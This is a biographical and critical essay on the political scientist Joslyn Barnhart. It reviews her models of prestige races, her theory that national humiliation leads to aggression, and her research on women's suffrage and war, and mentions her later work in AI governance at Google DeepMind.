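# Joslyn Barnhart: from international relations research to AI governance at Google DeepMind

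## Education and academic career

Joslyn Barnhart is an American political scientist. She spent roughly a decade as a university scholar of international relations, studying why states fight over their standing and how women's votes affect war, before moving to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to her page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, she is a Senior Research Scientist there and works on the safety and governance of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which may have dangerous capabilities).

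Barnhart's doctoral work was about races in which rival powers keep buying something expensive that does little for their safety, because the other side is buying it too. While teaching at the University of California, Santa Barbara, she also worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit that began in Oxford. Its staff page, *Joslyn Barnhart*, lists "the dynamics of technological competition" among her research subjects, along with the international governance of AI and reducing risk within firms. This overlap with her doctoral work probably best explains how she moved from studying war to working at an AI company.

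Barnhart received a BA from Reed College in Portland, Oregon, in May 1998, majoring in biology with a minor in psychology, according to the vita in her 2013 dissertation, *Prestige, Humiliation and International Politics*. She has more than once called the degree neuroscience, including in the student newspaper The Wesleyan Argus' *Professor's Bookshelf* in 2015. That description is reasonable, since her undergraduate thesis was on gene therapy for neurodegenerative diseases. She then lived in New York for some years before moving to California for graduate school. She first attended Claremont Graduate University, where she received an MA in international studies in May 2005. Her concentration was political theory, but her thesis, "The Neural Basis of Political Decision-Making", still drew on neuroscience.

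Barnhart's fellowships at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) began in 2006. In her third year she won a place at a summer school run by the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. On a wiki page introducing herself to the other students, she wrote that she was interested in evolutionary game theory and in why some norms of behaviour "stick" while others don't, and that she hoped to learn modelling methods that would help with her dissertation. She returned to Santa Fe in 2010 for a workshop on computational modelling. She won a UCLA teaching award in 2012 and a dissertation fellowship in nuclear security for 2012–13, and received her doctorate from UCLA in 2013. Her adviser was the political scientist Arthur Stein. Her committee also included Barry O'Neill, whose account of prestige she built on, and Robert Boyd, whose work on cultural evolution she cites.

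### The dissertation: races for prestige

Barnhart argued that states were seeking prestige when they conquered land that their own leaders thought worthless, and when they added missiles to arsenals that were already more than large enough. Most scholars of international relations, she wrote, instead treat politics among states as a competition for power, which states want for security or wealth.

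By Barnhart's definition, a state has prestige when the members of its group believe that the other members believe it has some desirable quality. A soldier who dies bravely and alone has honour but no prestige, since nobody knows. A bully may have a reputation, and others may obey it, but it has no prestige unless they also admire it. Status is harder to distinguish from prestige. Barnhart's example is the Soviet Union, which for most of the Cold War had the status of a great power without, in her judgement, the respect that goes with prestige.

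In her later work, Barnhart writes mostly about status, meaning a state's standing in the eyes of others, as shown by the deference and privileges it receives. Status is hard to measure. In *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022), a set of reviews of Barnhart's first book, Deborah Larson says that status shows in patterns of deference and in the rights a state expects.

Prestige in this sense is a fixed quantity, so when one state gains it, others lose it. To explain which states seek more of it, Barnhart amended social identity theory, a psychological theory other scholars of status had used, by proposing that a state measures itself against its own past. The original theory holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and want those groups to rank well. This implies that every state except the top one should always be striving for more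 prestige, which is plainly not the case. Barnhart drew her amendment from psychological research on violence, which had found that aggression comes less from people with a low opinion of themselves than from people whose high opinion of themselves has just been challenged. By this reasoning, the state most likely to seek prestige is one that used to rank high and has suffered a humiliation, a public event such as a surprising defeat or the loss of territory that lowers it in the eyes of others.

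This is an argument by analogy from persons to states, and some of the evidence for it is thin. To show that leaders want prestige for its own sake, Barnhart observes that those who demanded a "place in the sun" for their country rarely said what material good it would do. They may have had no such good in mind, but politicians also leave motives unstated for other reasons.

The theory also has a mathematical part, in two main steps. In the first, Barnhart simulated a population of states that meet in pairs and divide a good. Some play a "conflict" strategy, choosing how much to demand based on the risk that a high demand leads to a costly fight. Others play a "prestige" strategy and split the good in proportion to their relative prestige. In the versions of the model that run over time, states copy strategies that have recently worked well for others. She assigned power and prestige independently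 so that prestige would not just reflect military strength.

The prestige strategy did surprisingly well. In one set of 500 runs per setting, prestige players started as only a tenth of the population. Their strategy took over in about 40% of runs when every state could meet every other, and in all runs when prestige players dealt only with one another.

This is because conflict players keep getting into fights, most often when they have fairly little to lose, which tempts them to make greedy demands. When they could lose enough, they stop taking the risk, and deferring to prestige becomes less of an advantage. If anything, these simulation results contradict Barnhart's own argument in the dissertation's last chapter that states now have more reason than ever to rely on social rank because they could lose more from war than ever before.

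The second step is the one that produces races. Suppose that all states now respect prestige, and that each can pay to raise its own. Let $s$ be a state's prestige, $b$ the boost it can buy, and $x_i$ the prestige of each of the $n$ others it may meet. The highest price per meeting at which the boost is worth buying is

$$c^*=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s+b}{s+b+x_i}-\frac{s}{s+x_i}\right)$$

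which is just the average increase in the share it can expect to walk away with. Barnhart showed that $c^*$ falls as $s$ rises: the less prestige a state has, the more it will pay. To put numbers on it, take a boost of 2 and a single rival with prestige 10. A state with prestige 2 raises its share from about 17% to 29%. A state with prestige 10 only gets from 50% to about 55%. A humiliation, in this model, is a sudden drop in $s$, so it raises the price the state is willing to pay.

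Barnhart argued that the top state will ignore a bid from a state far below it but match one from a close rival, and the formula supports this. For a state with prestige 10, the same boost adds about 2.4 percentage points to its share against a rival with prestige 2 and about 4.5 points against an equal, so the leader has more reason to spend as its rival rises.

She then had ten such states play repeatedly, with different prices for the boost. At a low price, every state bought it in every round. At a very high price, a few of the lowest-ranked states bought some and then all buying stopped. At a somewhat lower price, two groups took turns overtaking each other. At a moderate price, the lowest-ranked states started buying, their spending pulled in the states above them, and the leader joined last, after which they all kept paying indefinitely. The value of the purchase to each state depends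 on how much the others are spending on it, so no state in this race needs to care about the thing itself. Barnhart saw this last pattern in the European scramble for African colonies in the late nineteenth century and in the American and Soviet nuclear build-up of the late 1960s.

A prestige race, as Barnhart models it, resembles the security dilemma, in which a state arms because it can't be sure whether its neighbour's new weapons are for defence or attack. But while the security dilemma depends on uncertainty about motives, states in a prestige race correctly see each other's purchases as bids for rank and still compete, even when this makes them somewhat less secure. This matters for policy because other states can sometimes give a rival the recognition it wants. Barnhart suggests a seat in decision-making councils, the leadership of a multilateral military operation, or even a state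 visit, though these would do little for a state that feared invasion.

The model is much simpler than the theory it serves. It assumes that the boost requires the same sacrifice from every state and that no state misreads a rival's motives. More seriously, the formula depends only on a state's current prestige, not its past. A fallen great power and a state that has always been middling will therefore sacrifice equally for the boost if their current prestige is equal, whereas the psychological argument holds that the fallen power should care more. The model supports the claim that losing prestige makes a given state more willing to sacrifice to regain some, but Barnhart has to rely on psychology and history to show that a fallen power cares more than a state that was never great.

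### Wesleyan and Santa Barbara

In January 2013 Barnhart presented a paper on humiliation at Wesleyan University, a liberal arts university in Connecticut. By 2015, when The Wesleyan Argus interviewed her, she was an assistant professor of government there. She was teaching one seminar on territory and conflict and another on psychology and international relations, in which students considered how findings from social psychology might apply to states. She also taught the large introductory course, where she liked to ask big questions without giving concrete answers.

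In the interview, Barnhart also explained why she had kept the dissertation's two historical cases as she turned it into a book. To show that concern for status drives behaviour, she said, you need cases with no obvious material benefit, such as colonies whose conquerors called them useless, or an arsenal of thirty thousand nuclear weapons where a hundred would have been catastrophic. This is a sensible way to find out whether the motive exists, but it doesn't show how much the motive matters in the more usual case, where a state also stands to gain land or money.

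By then she was also running online survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents different texts and compare their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a clear difference in their answers is probably due to the text. In her experiments, some people read that the United States was losing status, especially to China, while others read a reminder that it was the best nation in the world. Everyone then answered the same questions about foreign policy. An obvious weakness is that people who answer online surveys don't make military decisions.

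Scholars usually study what governments actually do through records of militarized interstate disputes, a standard unit of conflict data that covers threats, displays and uses of force between states, including war. Wars are rare, so including lesser clashes gives statisticians far more cases to analyse, but it also groups threats with invasions. Barnhart's book combined these data with survey experiments and historical cases. In his introduction to the roundtable, Brian Rathbun wrote that he had seen two of the three in very good books but never all three. In her reply to the reviewers, Barnhart conceded that indirect measures of humiliation can never fully rule out other explanations, but she argued that the more varied the evidence, the harder it is to make a rival explanation fit all of it.

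Her other line of research, on women's suffrage and war, belongs to an older argument about the democratic peace. The claim that democracies rarely fight one another is well supported. Scholars call this the dyadic version because it concerns pairs of states. The monadic version, which holds that democracies fight less in general, is still disputed.

Barnhart won Wesleyan's Carol Baker Memorial Prize for teaching and research in 2019. The university then gave her tenure and promoted her to associate professor from 1 July 2020 (Drake, 2020, *5 Faculty Conferred Tenure, 4 Promoted*). By 25 July 2022, the date of the roundtable, she was teaching at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Her rank there is unclear. GovAI calls her Professor of International Relations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says only "faculty", and others have introduced her as an assistant professor.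 These descriptions may differ only because Americans often use "professor" for all three academic ranks.

She has published as Joslyn Barnhart and Joslyn N. Barnhart, and Wesleyan listed her as Joslyn Barnhart Trager. Her academic books are *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020), which she wrote alone, and *The Suffragist Peace* (2023), which she wrote with the political scientist Robert F. Trager. The publication index Exaly lists four journal articles under *Joslyn N Barnhart* (2024): "Status Competition and Territorial Aggression" in *Security Studies* (2016), "Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression" in *World Politics* (2017), "The Suffragist Peace," written with co-authors, in *International Organization* (2020), and "The Consequences of Defeat" in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* (2021).

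## How humiliation leads states to aggression

In *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020), a book that grew out of her dissertation, Barnhart argues that a humiliated state is more likely than others to turn aggressive, often years later and often against a country that played no part in the humiliation. She treats Germany's reaction to its humiliation at the end of the First World War as one case of a broader pattern.

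Barnhart defines national humiliation as what people who identify with a state feel when an international event undeservedly threatens its image. People who think their country brought a loss on itself feel shame instead, and have nobody else to blame.

### From the event to the response

A state can be humiliated by failing at something that a state of its rank should manage, such as by losing quickly to a weaker army or giving up part of its homeland. It can also be humiliated when other states deny it rights that it thinks come with its rank. In the roundtable by Rathbun and colleagues, Deborah Larson gives the examples of a sphere of influence among its neighbours and a say in questions of global importance. A state can feel humiliated even if nobody meant to insult it. The humiliation comes from the gap between the treatment it expects and the treatment it gets, so would-be great powers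 are easier to humiliate than small states with modest expectations. Repeated slights hurt more because a state can't dismiss them as accidents.

Humiliation produces both outrage and self-doubt. Outrage makes people want to retaliate, but self-doubt makes them afraid of failing again, so a humiliated state is careful. It may also be too weak to act yet. After the 1856 Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War on terms that humiliated Russia, the Russian foreign minister said his country was "concentrating".

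The state's response depends on how badly the event humiliated it and how much confidence it has left. Barnhart distinguishes five responses. The most timid is to withdraw from international affairs, perhaps only until the state has recovered. The state may instead protest, demand an apology or oppose its humiliator's policies. It may acquire status symbols such as nuclear weapons, a space programme or aircraft carriers. It may attack a weaker state. The most satisfying and most dangerous response is to take military revenge on the state that humiliated it.

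Attacking a weaker state is the least obvious of these. Barnhart calls it third-party aggression when the victim had no part in the humiliation. In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), she argued that great powers have the most to lose from a second humiliation, so they avoid revenge and show their strength against a state they can beat. Ordinary citizens may still prefer revenge. *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression* (2016) explains that leaders, unlike the public, have to worry about whether the army could carry it out, and that they care more about whether other governments will keep deferring to them.

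It is less clear why beating a weak country should impress anyone. Blankenship (2016) noted in *Article Review 62* that, on the usual view of reputation, others learn much about a state's strength and resolve only from costly or unexpected acts. Larson counts this in Barnhart's favour. If an easy victory doesn't make a state's threats more credible, a calculating state has little reason to seek one, and an emotional motive becomes more plausible. This inference holds only if the state gains nothing else from its victory, which is why Barnhart looked for historical cases without an obvious material benefit.

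### Evidence from surveys and conflict records

Barnhart tested the first part of the chain on Americans. In her survey experiment, as Michael Masterson describes it, each respondent read one of four short texts about a threat to American status, or no text at all in the control group. Some of the texts were about military failures and others about foreign disrespect for American rights. Everyone then rated how strongly they felt several emotions, including humiliation, and answered questions about four aggressive policies. (Larson counts two experiments where Masterson and Joseph Parent count one, perhaps because there were two kinds of text.)

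People who read one of the texts felt more humiliated and were more supportive of the aggressive policies. Those who identified closely with the United States felt the most humiliated. The effect on policy views seemed larger among Democrats, who usually support such policies less than Republicans do. Democrats who read one of the texts supported the policies about as much as Republicans who read the same one.

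Barnhart then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here a feeling. Some of the effect seemed to pass through humiliation, but Larson reports that anger was the stronger route. The method assumes that the possible routes don't influence one another. Masterson explains that this assumption could fail if a respondent concluded from the text that the country was in danger and felt humiliated because of that. The analysis might then attribute to humiliation an effect that came from worry about security.

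The experiment is also limited because its control group read nothing. It can't show whether an undeserved setback affects people differently from a deserved one, a comparison that Kathleen Powers finds missing from the whole book. Any worrying news about foreign policy might also have had a similar effect.

In the book's data on militarized interstate disputes, states that had suffered a military defeat were 42% more likely to initiate a dispute in the following ten years than states that had not. One explanation that doesn't involve humiliation is that the loser still wants what it was fighting for. Powers finds this less convincing for another of Barnhart's findings, that losing to a weaker state also makes later conflict more likely. She may be right, but a state that lost to a weaker opponent has better reason to expect to win the next time.

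The dispute data also offer some support for the later steps in the argument. After twenty years, great powers were more likely to direct their aggression at third parties, while minor powers were more likely to target the state that had defeated them. Masterson takes the periods of ten and twenty years as evidence that states wait until they have recovered. But a higher rate of aggression over a whole decade doesn't show this by itself, because the rate would be the same if every state had struck in the first year.

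The 2017 article uses a different dataset, covering changes of territory from 1816 to 2000. According to *Supplementary Material for Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression*, Barnhart started with an existing list of 826 changes and added 65 in which a state claimed land without occupying it, mostly in Africa, because planting a flag may be enough to win prestige. She also recoded how the land changed hands. The original list used "cession" whenever part of a territory passed from one state to another, whether the loser had agreed to a fair exchange or given in to force. Barnhart needed to separate these cases because her theory is about coerced losses.

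Each observation is a pair of states in a given year, with one as the possible attacker. Possible attackers that had suffered a coerced loss in the previous twenty years tried to take territory by coercion in 0.68% of observations (176 out of about 26,000), more than three times the rate of 0.21% (309 out of about 150,000) for those that had not.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because some states, such as large empires, both lose and take a lot of territory. Barnhart therefore also compared each pair of states with itself at different times, controlling for factors such as relative power and how much territory was changing hands in the region. In that analysis, the odds of an attempted gain were about 1.54 times as high after a coerced loss, while voluntary losses had no clear effect. This supports the theory, because a state that gives up land by agreement also ends up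 with less land but hasn't suffered the same humiliation. The comparison is imperfect, though, because states are presumably most willing to give up the land they value least.

In an even simpler test, she compared the twenty years before a loss with the twenty years after it. Across 35 observations, attempted gains were 18.9% more likely after the loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Among great powers, they were 48% more likely, or 43% when cases of revenge were excluded. Both of these differences are statistically significant, but they come from only ten and seven observations, respectively.

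The same data show that great powers rarely took revenge. Of their 126 attempted gains, 118 (94%) were against third parties, compared with 37 of 46 (80%) for other states. The great powers' high share is not very surprising, because each can reach dozens of countries and only one or two of those are likely to have humiliated it recently. The gap between the two groups fits Barnhart's theory that great powers are more cautious about revenge, but some of it may just reflect the larger number of countries they can reach.

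### The Scramble for Africa and the Cold War

Barnhart's main historical case is the start of the Scramble for Africa, which ended with European states in control of about 95% of the continent. She concentrated on the first few decisions, between 1881 and 1884, because leaders didn't yet think they were in a race. Later, a government might take land just to keep a rival from getting it. She also distrusted the economic reasons that leaders gave for their conquests, because leaders often came up with these reasons afterwards to win over a sceptical public. She does not claim that status explains every conquest that followed.

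France started a war with Prussia in 1870, expecting to win quickly. By 1871 it had lost the war and the provinces of Alsace and Lorraine, German troops had marched through Paris, and the Prussian king had taken the title of German emperor in the palace of Versailles. France was too weak to take revenge. In 1881 it took Tunisia instead, encouraged by the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who wanted to distract the French from Alsace and Lorraine. The French prime minister, Jules Ferry, had been sceptical of colonies, but according to Blankenship's summary of the case, arguments about status persuaded him once he was in office. Voters were not persuaded and soon threw out his government over Tunisia.

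In 1882 Britain put down an uprising in Egypt and occupied the country without France, which had helped build the Suez Canal and saw itself as the leading power there. The French government feared sinking to the rank of Italy or Spain and responded by annexing part of the Congo. Barnhart could find no good economic, strategic or domestic reason for the annexation.

Germany came next. Bismarck had long opposed colonies because they drained resources that Germany needed in Europe. When he asked about taking Angra Pequeña, a bay in what is now Namibia, the British government didn't take the request seriously. In 1884 he took it anyway, along with Togo and Cameroon. By early 1885 Germany had acquired over 1.2 million square kilometres, and it added only 182,000 more in the rest of the scramble. The German example is probably the most persuasive part of the case, because Bismarck reversed a settled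 policy so soon after the slight.

The French part is weaker, mainly because of the timing. Blankenship doubted that the theory could explain why France waited ten years to respond to its defeat. Barnhart described the 1870s as a period of withdrawal, but Barnhart's list of cases includes a French gain in Cochinchina (southern Vietnam) in 1874. If France was strong enough to expand in Asia three years after the war, weakness doesn't fully explain why it waited until 1881 to do so in Africa.

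Some historians also think French policy changed before either Tunisia or Egypt. *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa* (put online in 2009) dates the change to 1879–80, when Paris became willing to make political claims in West Africa and to pay for them. *Republicanism, Railway Imperialism, and the French Empire in Africa, 1879–1889* (2011) traces the African railway schemes of 1879 to an understanding between railway companies and the newly victorious republican parties. These companies were mostly interested in land that France already held, so they don't explain Tunisia or the Congo. But if France had turned towards expansion in Africa by 1880, the British occupation of Egypt may have done less to cause the move into the Congo than Barnhart believed.

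Another question is why Britain didn't feel humiliated. It had said that a German colony at Angra Pequeña would go against its "legitimate rights", yet British officials apologised to the Germans when Germany took the bay. Blankenship asked whether anyone could recognise a humiliating event in advance. Parent similarly complains about the book that if humiliation can come from anyone, intended or not, and needn't follow from a real change in power, it is hard to say which cases should count. He adds that the empires of the time behaved much alike, though only one of them had lost the Franco-Prussian War.

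The Cold War case is about disrespect as well as failure. Soviet leaders had long resented American spy flights over their territory but kept quiet because they couldn't reach the planes. After they shot one down in May 1960, Nikita Khrushchev demanded an apology from President Eisenhower as a condition for holding a planned summit. Eisenhower refused, and relations froze. Two years later, in the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States made the Soviet Union withdraw its missiles from Cuba. Barnhart argues that this humiliation led to the Soviet nuclear build-up of the late 1960s.

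The Soviet diplomat Arkady Shevchenko, who later defected, remembered it in much the same way. In an extract from his memoir *Breaking with Moscow*, published in Time, he recalls that whenever someone opposed the build-up, someone else would ask, "Remember Cuba?" He also recalls a usually calm deputy foreign minister vowing that they would never again tolerate such humiliation. This is good evidence that officials felt humiliated and connected the feeling to the weapons. But it can't show that they would have built fewer weapons without the humiliation, because a state that has just had to back down also has an ordinary security reason to arm.

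### Anger, status and stories about the past

Two of the roundtable's reviewers doubt that humiliation is the right emotion. Larson observes that Americans seem to react to humiliating events with anger, which goes with a feeling of strength, whereas Barnhart describes humiliated states as full of self-doubt. Parent says that the book isn't about humiliation at all. He follows the legal scholar William Ian Miller, who sees humiliation as the deflation of a pretence. Humiliation in this sense requires a society with many shared values, which states mostly lack. Parent also thinks that both shame and humiliation tend to push people away from conflict, and that envy, jealousy and indignation are more likely reasons to fight.

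Barnhart replied that anger and humiliation respond to different remedies. An apology can often settle anger, but it settles only the sense of injustice in humiliation, and the humiliated party still has to prove that it is capable. This would explain why a state might attack a weak bystander, since the attack provides a success even though it doesn't punish the culprit. Her answer is useful because researchers could test it by checking whether apologies calm states that have suffered an insult more than states that have also failed at something. But it doesn't address her own experiment's finding that anger was the stronger route to aggressive views.

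In the book's last chapter, *The Attenuation and Prevention of National Humiliation*, Barnhart recommends apologies, as well as leadership roles and other peaceful outlets for states that have suffered setbacks. She also warns against treaties that write a country's inferiority into law. She recognises that other states may not agree that anything humiliating happened, or may fear that a more confident rival will demand more.

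Another difficulty is that the evidence for this psychology comes from individuals. In *Humiliation in context*, Vorster, Dumont and Waldzus (2025) analysed 2,635 accounts of humiliation from 1,048 people and found that its effect on the self depends on whether people experienced it personally or vicariously. Most citizens experience a national humiliation vicariously, so they may not react like someone who has been personally insulted.

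Powers asked how humiliation differs from the general pursuit of status. Italy and Britain joined the scramble without having suffered a humiliation, and the United States matched the Soviet build-up without one. Barnhart answered that humiliation, "or fear of it", is behind all status-seeking. Italy, for example, foresaw that it would look like a failure if it didn't keep up with its peers. This extends the theory to cover those cases. But the theory was attractive because it could predict when states would care most about status, and that is much harder if fear of humiliation counts, since a state can feel it at any time.

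Parent also notes Barnhart's admission in the book that assertive acts often fail to improve a state's image abroad, though they do seem to raise its people's esteem for it. He compares such policies to placebos. Barnhart rejected the comparison, arguing that a country's confidence doesn't depend only on the judgement of others. She said that if she wrote the book again she would say much more about what restores that confidence, and suggested that diplomatic victories, advanced technology and large public works might also do so. France fits this argument awkwardly, because her 2016 article stressed that French and German leaders were mainly trying to impress other states and often ignored their own publics. It is also hard to see how taking Tunisia raised the French people's esteem for their country if voters punished the man who took it.

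Barnhart conceded most of what Masterson said about her methods. He pointed out that besides humiliating a country, wars and lost territory change its economy, politics and military doctrine. He also noted that she chose historical cases in which aggression did follow, so they can illustrate the theory but can't show that the outcome would have been different without humiliation. He proposed adding similar cases in which nobody was humiliated. Barnhart still defended her indirect measures because they let her study whom a state attacks, which is hard to learn by making individuals feel humiliated.

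Masterson took the more direct approach in *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences*, using survey and laboratory experiments in which humiliation from one situation carries over into an unrelated decision. This helps separate the effect of the emotion from that of people's beliefs about the event that caused it. His theory is about bargaining. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1, the first would win a war with probability $p$, and war would do them harm worth $a$ and $b$ respectively. Both then prefer peace if the first state gets a share between $p-a$ and $p+b$, a range of width $a+b$. Masterson argues that humiliation makes people less sensitive to the harm of conflict, which shrinks this range, and more conscious of the status they might lose, which makes it harder to accept a poor deal. With fewer deals that both sides can accept, bargaining is more likely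 to fail. He presents his results as the first experimental evidence of their kind.

Even if humiliation makes people more willing to fight, it may not last for decades unless something sustains it. The Chinese "century of humiliation" began with the First Opium War in 1839, but Masterson notes that the slogan "never forget national humiliation" only became popular in 1915. He suggests that politicians, through the stories they tell, help determine whether and when an event counts as a humiliation. Powers wonders whether such stories are just one form of nationalism, and whether another unifying story might lead to much the same foreign policy. The philosopher Raamy Majeed has argued that the narratives, rather than an emotion people feel, produce the effects attributed to humiliation.

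Much of the historical evidence consists of leaders saying that they felt humiliated. The book encourages readers to take these statements as honest accounts of how leaders and their publics feel. Parent thinks that is far too trusting, since calling something a humiliation is a good way to justify an extreme response. Brian Rathbun finds all of the book's themes in the Russian government's justification for invading Ukraine in 2022, although a government that merely wanted an excuse would have said the same things.

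Barnhart replied that leaders probably do three things. They repeat what voters already feel to win elections, they keep old national myths alive, and they sometimes stir up new anger that increases support for an aggressive policy. She said that scholars know little about how large each effect is. Until they know more, it will be hard to judge the danger from what she calls "humiliation entrepreneurs".

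## Women's votes and war

In her theory of humiliation, Barnhart mostly treats a state as a single actor with one set of feelings. In her other main line of research, she studied how a state's foreign policy changes when different people choose its leaders. The largest change in who chose leaders came when women gained the vote, starting in New Zealand in 1893. Many suffragists had expected this to bring peace. The American campaigner Elizabeth Cady Stanton predicted in 1872 that it would begin a "golden age of peace".

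In *The Suffragist Peace*, an October 2020 article, Barnhart and the political scientists Robert Trager, Elizabeth Saunders and Allan Dafoe argued that democracies where women vote start fewer conflicts, especially with one another. Women are on average less willing than men to support the use of force, and leaders who want to stay in office have to take this into account when women can vote. Trager and Dafoe have also worked on AI governance.

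If this is right, scholars of the democratic peace have credited democracy in general with an effect that depended on women being able to vote. The abstract of a July 2018 draft of *The Suffragist Peace* suggested that women's suffrage, "not merely the rise of democracy itself", was the cause of the democratic peace. The published abstract calls women's suffrage "essential" for it. This more modest claim fits the theory better, because votes can restrain only leaders who have to win elections.

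### How men and women judge the use of force

In polls, American women had long supported war less than American men did. But a poll taken during a crisis is hard to interpret, because people may support a war that their president has already threatened while wishing he had not. Barnhart and her three coauthors therefore used a meta-analysis to pool the results of survey experiments that described different stages and outcomes of a crisis.

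The 2018 draft covers 19 studies with more than 20,000 respondents in six countries. The authors tried to include every experiment up to 2016 in which international relations scholars had asked a nationally representative sample about a conflict between countries. They added four of their own, in Egypt, Israel, Turkey and the United States.

Fifteen of the experiments, with 14,071 respondents, measured support for using force. On average, 51% of men and 38% of women supported it, a gap of 14 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. Men were more supportive in every experiment, though the gap ranged from 4 points in Israel to 30 points in a small American study. The Israeli gap could easily be due to chance, as could a 5-point gap in an experiment where most men and most women supported attacking an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory.

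Sex isn't the only thing that affects support for force. When asked similar questions about a dispute over resources in the Mediterranean, 55% of Turkish women supported force, compared with 41% of Israeli men. This is consistent with the theory, which depends only on women being less willing to use force than the men in their own country.

Indecision may explain some of the gap. FES, a German political foundation, reports that women are more likely than men to answer "don't know" to questions about hard security topics. In three of the authors' own experiments, only people who answered above 5 on a ten-point scale counted as supporters of force, so an unsure person who chose the middle counted the same as a firm opponent.

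The draft also compares how men and women punish leaders who make a threat and then back down. These domestic penalties are called audience costs. Researchers can measure them by comparing approval of a leader who backs down with approval of one who stayed out of the conflict from the start. In the usual theory, audience costs make threats more believable because other governments know that backing down would hurt the leader at home.

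Women impose higher audience costs than men, meaning that they withdraw more approval from a leader who makes an empty threat instead of staying out of a conflict. This is consistent with a preference for peace, because women approve more of leaders who stay out, which leaves more approval to lose. Most women who punish a leader for an empty threat object mainly to its aggressiveness, whereas men are more concerned that breaking one's word will damage the country's reputation in later bargaining.

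Suppose, with invented numbers, that 65% of women approve of a leader who stays out, 45% of one who threatens and backs down, and 35% of one who goes to war. The audience cost is 20 points, but a leader who has already made the threat still keeps more of women's approval by backing down than by fighting. If the figures for men are 50%, 35% and 50%, the audience cost is only 15 points, but the leader keeps more of their approval by fighting. Women voters therefore give leaders a reason not to make threats but little reason to carry them out. A high audience cost doesn't necessarily make a threat more believable, because voters may dislike war even more than backing down.

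### From voters to a democratic peace

Women's preferences can influence foreign policy because women voters change what existing politicians have to do to win and may also elect different politicians (Cohen and Karim 2021, *Does More Equality for Women Mean Less War?*).

The average gap is large enough to matter in a close decision. If 51% of men and 38% of women supported force, an all-male electorate would narrowly favour it, but an electorate with equal numbers of men and women would oppose it, with about 45% in favour. However, governments don't hold a referendum before each threat, and the men and women of 1920 may not have differed as much as those in recent surveys.

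"The Suffragist Peace" predicted that suffrage would produce both a monadic peace and a dyadic one because of how states respond to each other. Masterson's bargaining model, which he applied to humiliation, shows how one change in voters' preferences could do this. Suppose two states have an equal chance of winning a war over something worth 1, and war would do each of them harm worth 0.1. Both prefer a peaceful split that gives the first state between 0.4 and 0.6. If women gain the vote in the first state and the harm war does to its government doubles, the range widens to between 0.3 and 0.6. The two states should then find it easier to agree, which is the monadic effect. If women gain the vote in the second state too, with the same result, the range widens to between 0.3 and 0.7. Peace is therefore most likely between two democracies where women vote, which is the dyadic effect.

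In the same model, however, the first state's government will now accept as little as 0.3, which may tempt an opponent to demand more and make threats to get it. A peaceful electorate could then reduce the number of disputes its country starts without making it much safer from disputes that others start.

### The record of disputes

In *How Women Make the World Safe for Democracy*, an excerpt from their book, Barnhart and Trager (2023) summarise how often pairs of countries had militarized disputes between 1816 and 2010. The table compares each type of pair with two democracies where women could vote. The exact figure for two democracies without women's suffrage comes from *Suffragist Peace*, a review of the book by the political scientist Sabrina Karim (2024).

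| Pair of countries | Relative likelihood of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two democracies where women vote | 1 |
| Two democracies, with women voting in only one | About 1 |
| Two democracies where women don't vote | 3.2 |
| Two autocracies | More than 3 |
| An autocracy and a democracy where women vote | 3.8 |
| An autocracy and a democracy where women don't vote | 4.5 |

Democracies without women voters seem to have been about as likely to clash with one another as autocracies were. One such clash was at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, where Britain and France almost went to war in 1898. This result is consistent with the draft's finding that democratic institutions alone were not associated with peace between pairs of states.

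The table also shows that suffrage mattered far more between two democracies than between a democracy and an autocracy. When the other country was an autocracy, women's suffrage was associated with a fall from 4.5 to 3.8, or about 16%. If women's votes in each country reduced the risk by that much, two democracies where women vote would have a figure of about 2.3. The actual figure is 1, and it is also about 1 when women vote in only one of the two. Under the bargaining model, one would expect the figure for pairs where women vote in one country to fall between the figures for both and for neither.

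Perhaps one reluctant electorate is enough to keep the peace when both governments have to answer to voters. These pairs may also be unusual. They could exist only after 1893, and they became rare once nearly all democracies let women vote. One example is Britain and France between the world wars, when women could vote in Britain but not in France, and a shared fear of Germany gave the two countries a strong reason to cooperate.

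A similar problem affects the main comparison. Most pairs of democracies without women voters existed before 1920, while most pairs with them existed after 1945, when many democracies were allied against the Soviet Union and traded heavily with one another. Barnhart and Trager accept that nuclear weapons, capitalism and international organisations may also have made the world more peaceful. According to the draft, the effects of suffrage hold across time periods and don't seem to come from other factors. This helps, but any one period may have few democracies of one kind to compare with the other.

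Barnhart and Trager also tested the theory by comparing countries with themselves over time. They found that countries were 20% less likely to initiate conflict in the twenty years after women gained the vote than in the twenty years before.

This comparison is hard to interpret because many countries gave women the vote just after a world war. For a country that did so in 1919, the twenty years before include the First World War, while the twenty years after end as the Second World War begins. For one that did so in 1945, the years before include the Second World War and the years after include no world war. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore make suffrage appear to reduce war even if it had no effect.

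War may also have helped women get the vote. Webster, Chen and Beardsley (2019), in *Conflict, Peace, and the Evolution of Women's Empowerment*, studied how preparing for and fighting wars changes women's influence in society. According to Cohen and Karim, the study found that wars, especially those between states, were followed by fairly short-lived gains in women's political power. If a war leads to women's suffrage and also leaves a country too exhausted to fight again soon, suffrage and peace will be correlated without one causing the other.

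Barnhart and Trager's best answer is a comparison with reforms that gave the vote to more men but not to women. Increasing the share of men who could vote made a country 27% more likely to become involved in a dispute over the next twenty years. If larger electorates in general made countries more peaceful, these reforms should have reduced that likelihood. After an 1884 law doubled Britain's electorate to include 60% of men, for example, Britain started at least eight wars with non-European peoples in the following fifteen years.

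This is useful evidence against the idea that any extension of the vote brings peace. It is weaker evidence that male voters caused the wars. Britain's wars after 1884 coincided with the Scramble for Africa, which Barnhart explains elsewhere by governments' concern for status. The two percentages also measure different things, since a country can become involved in a dispute without initiating it. In the 2018 draft, other extensions of the vote had no discernible effect on conflict, so the 27% may depend on the method of analysis.

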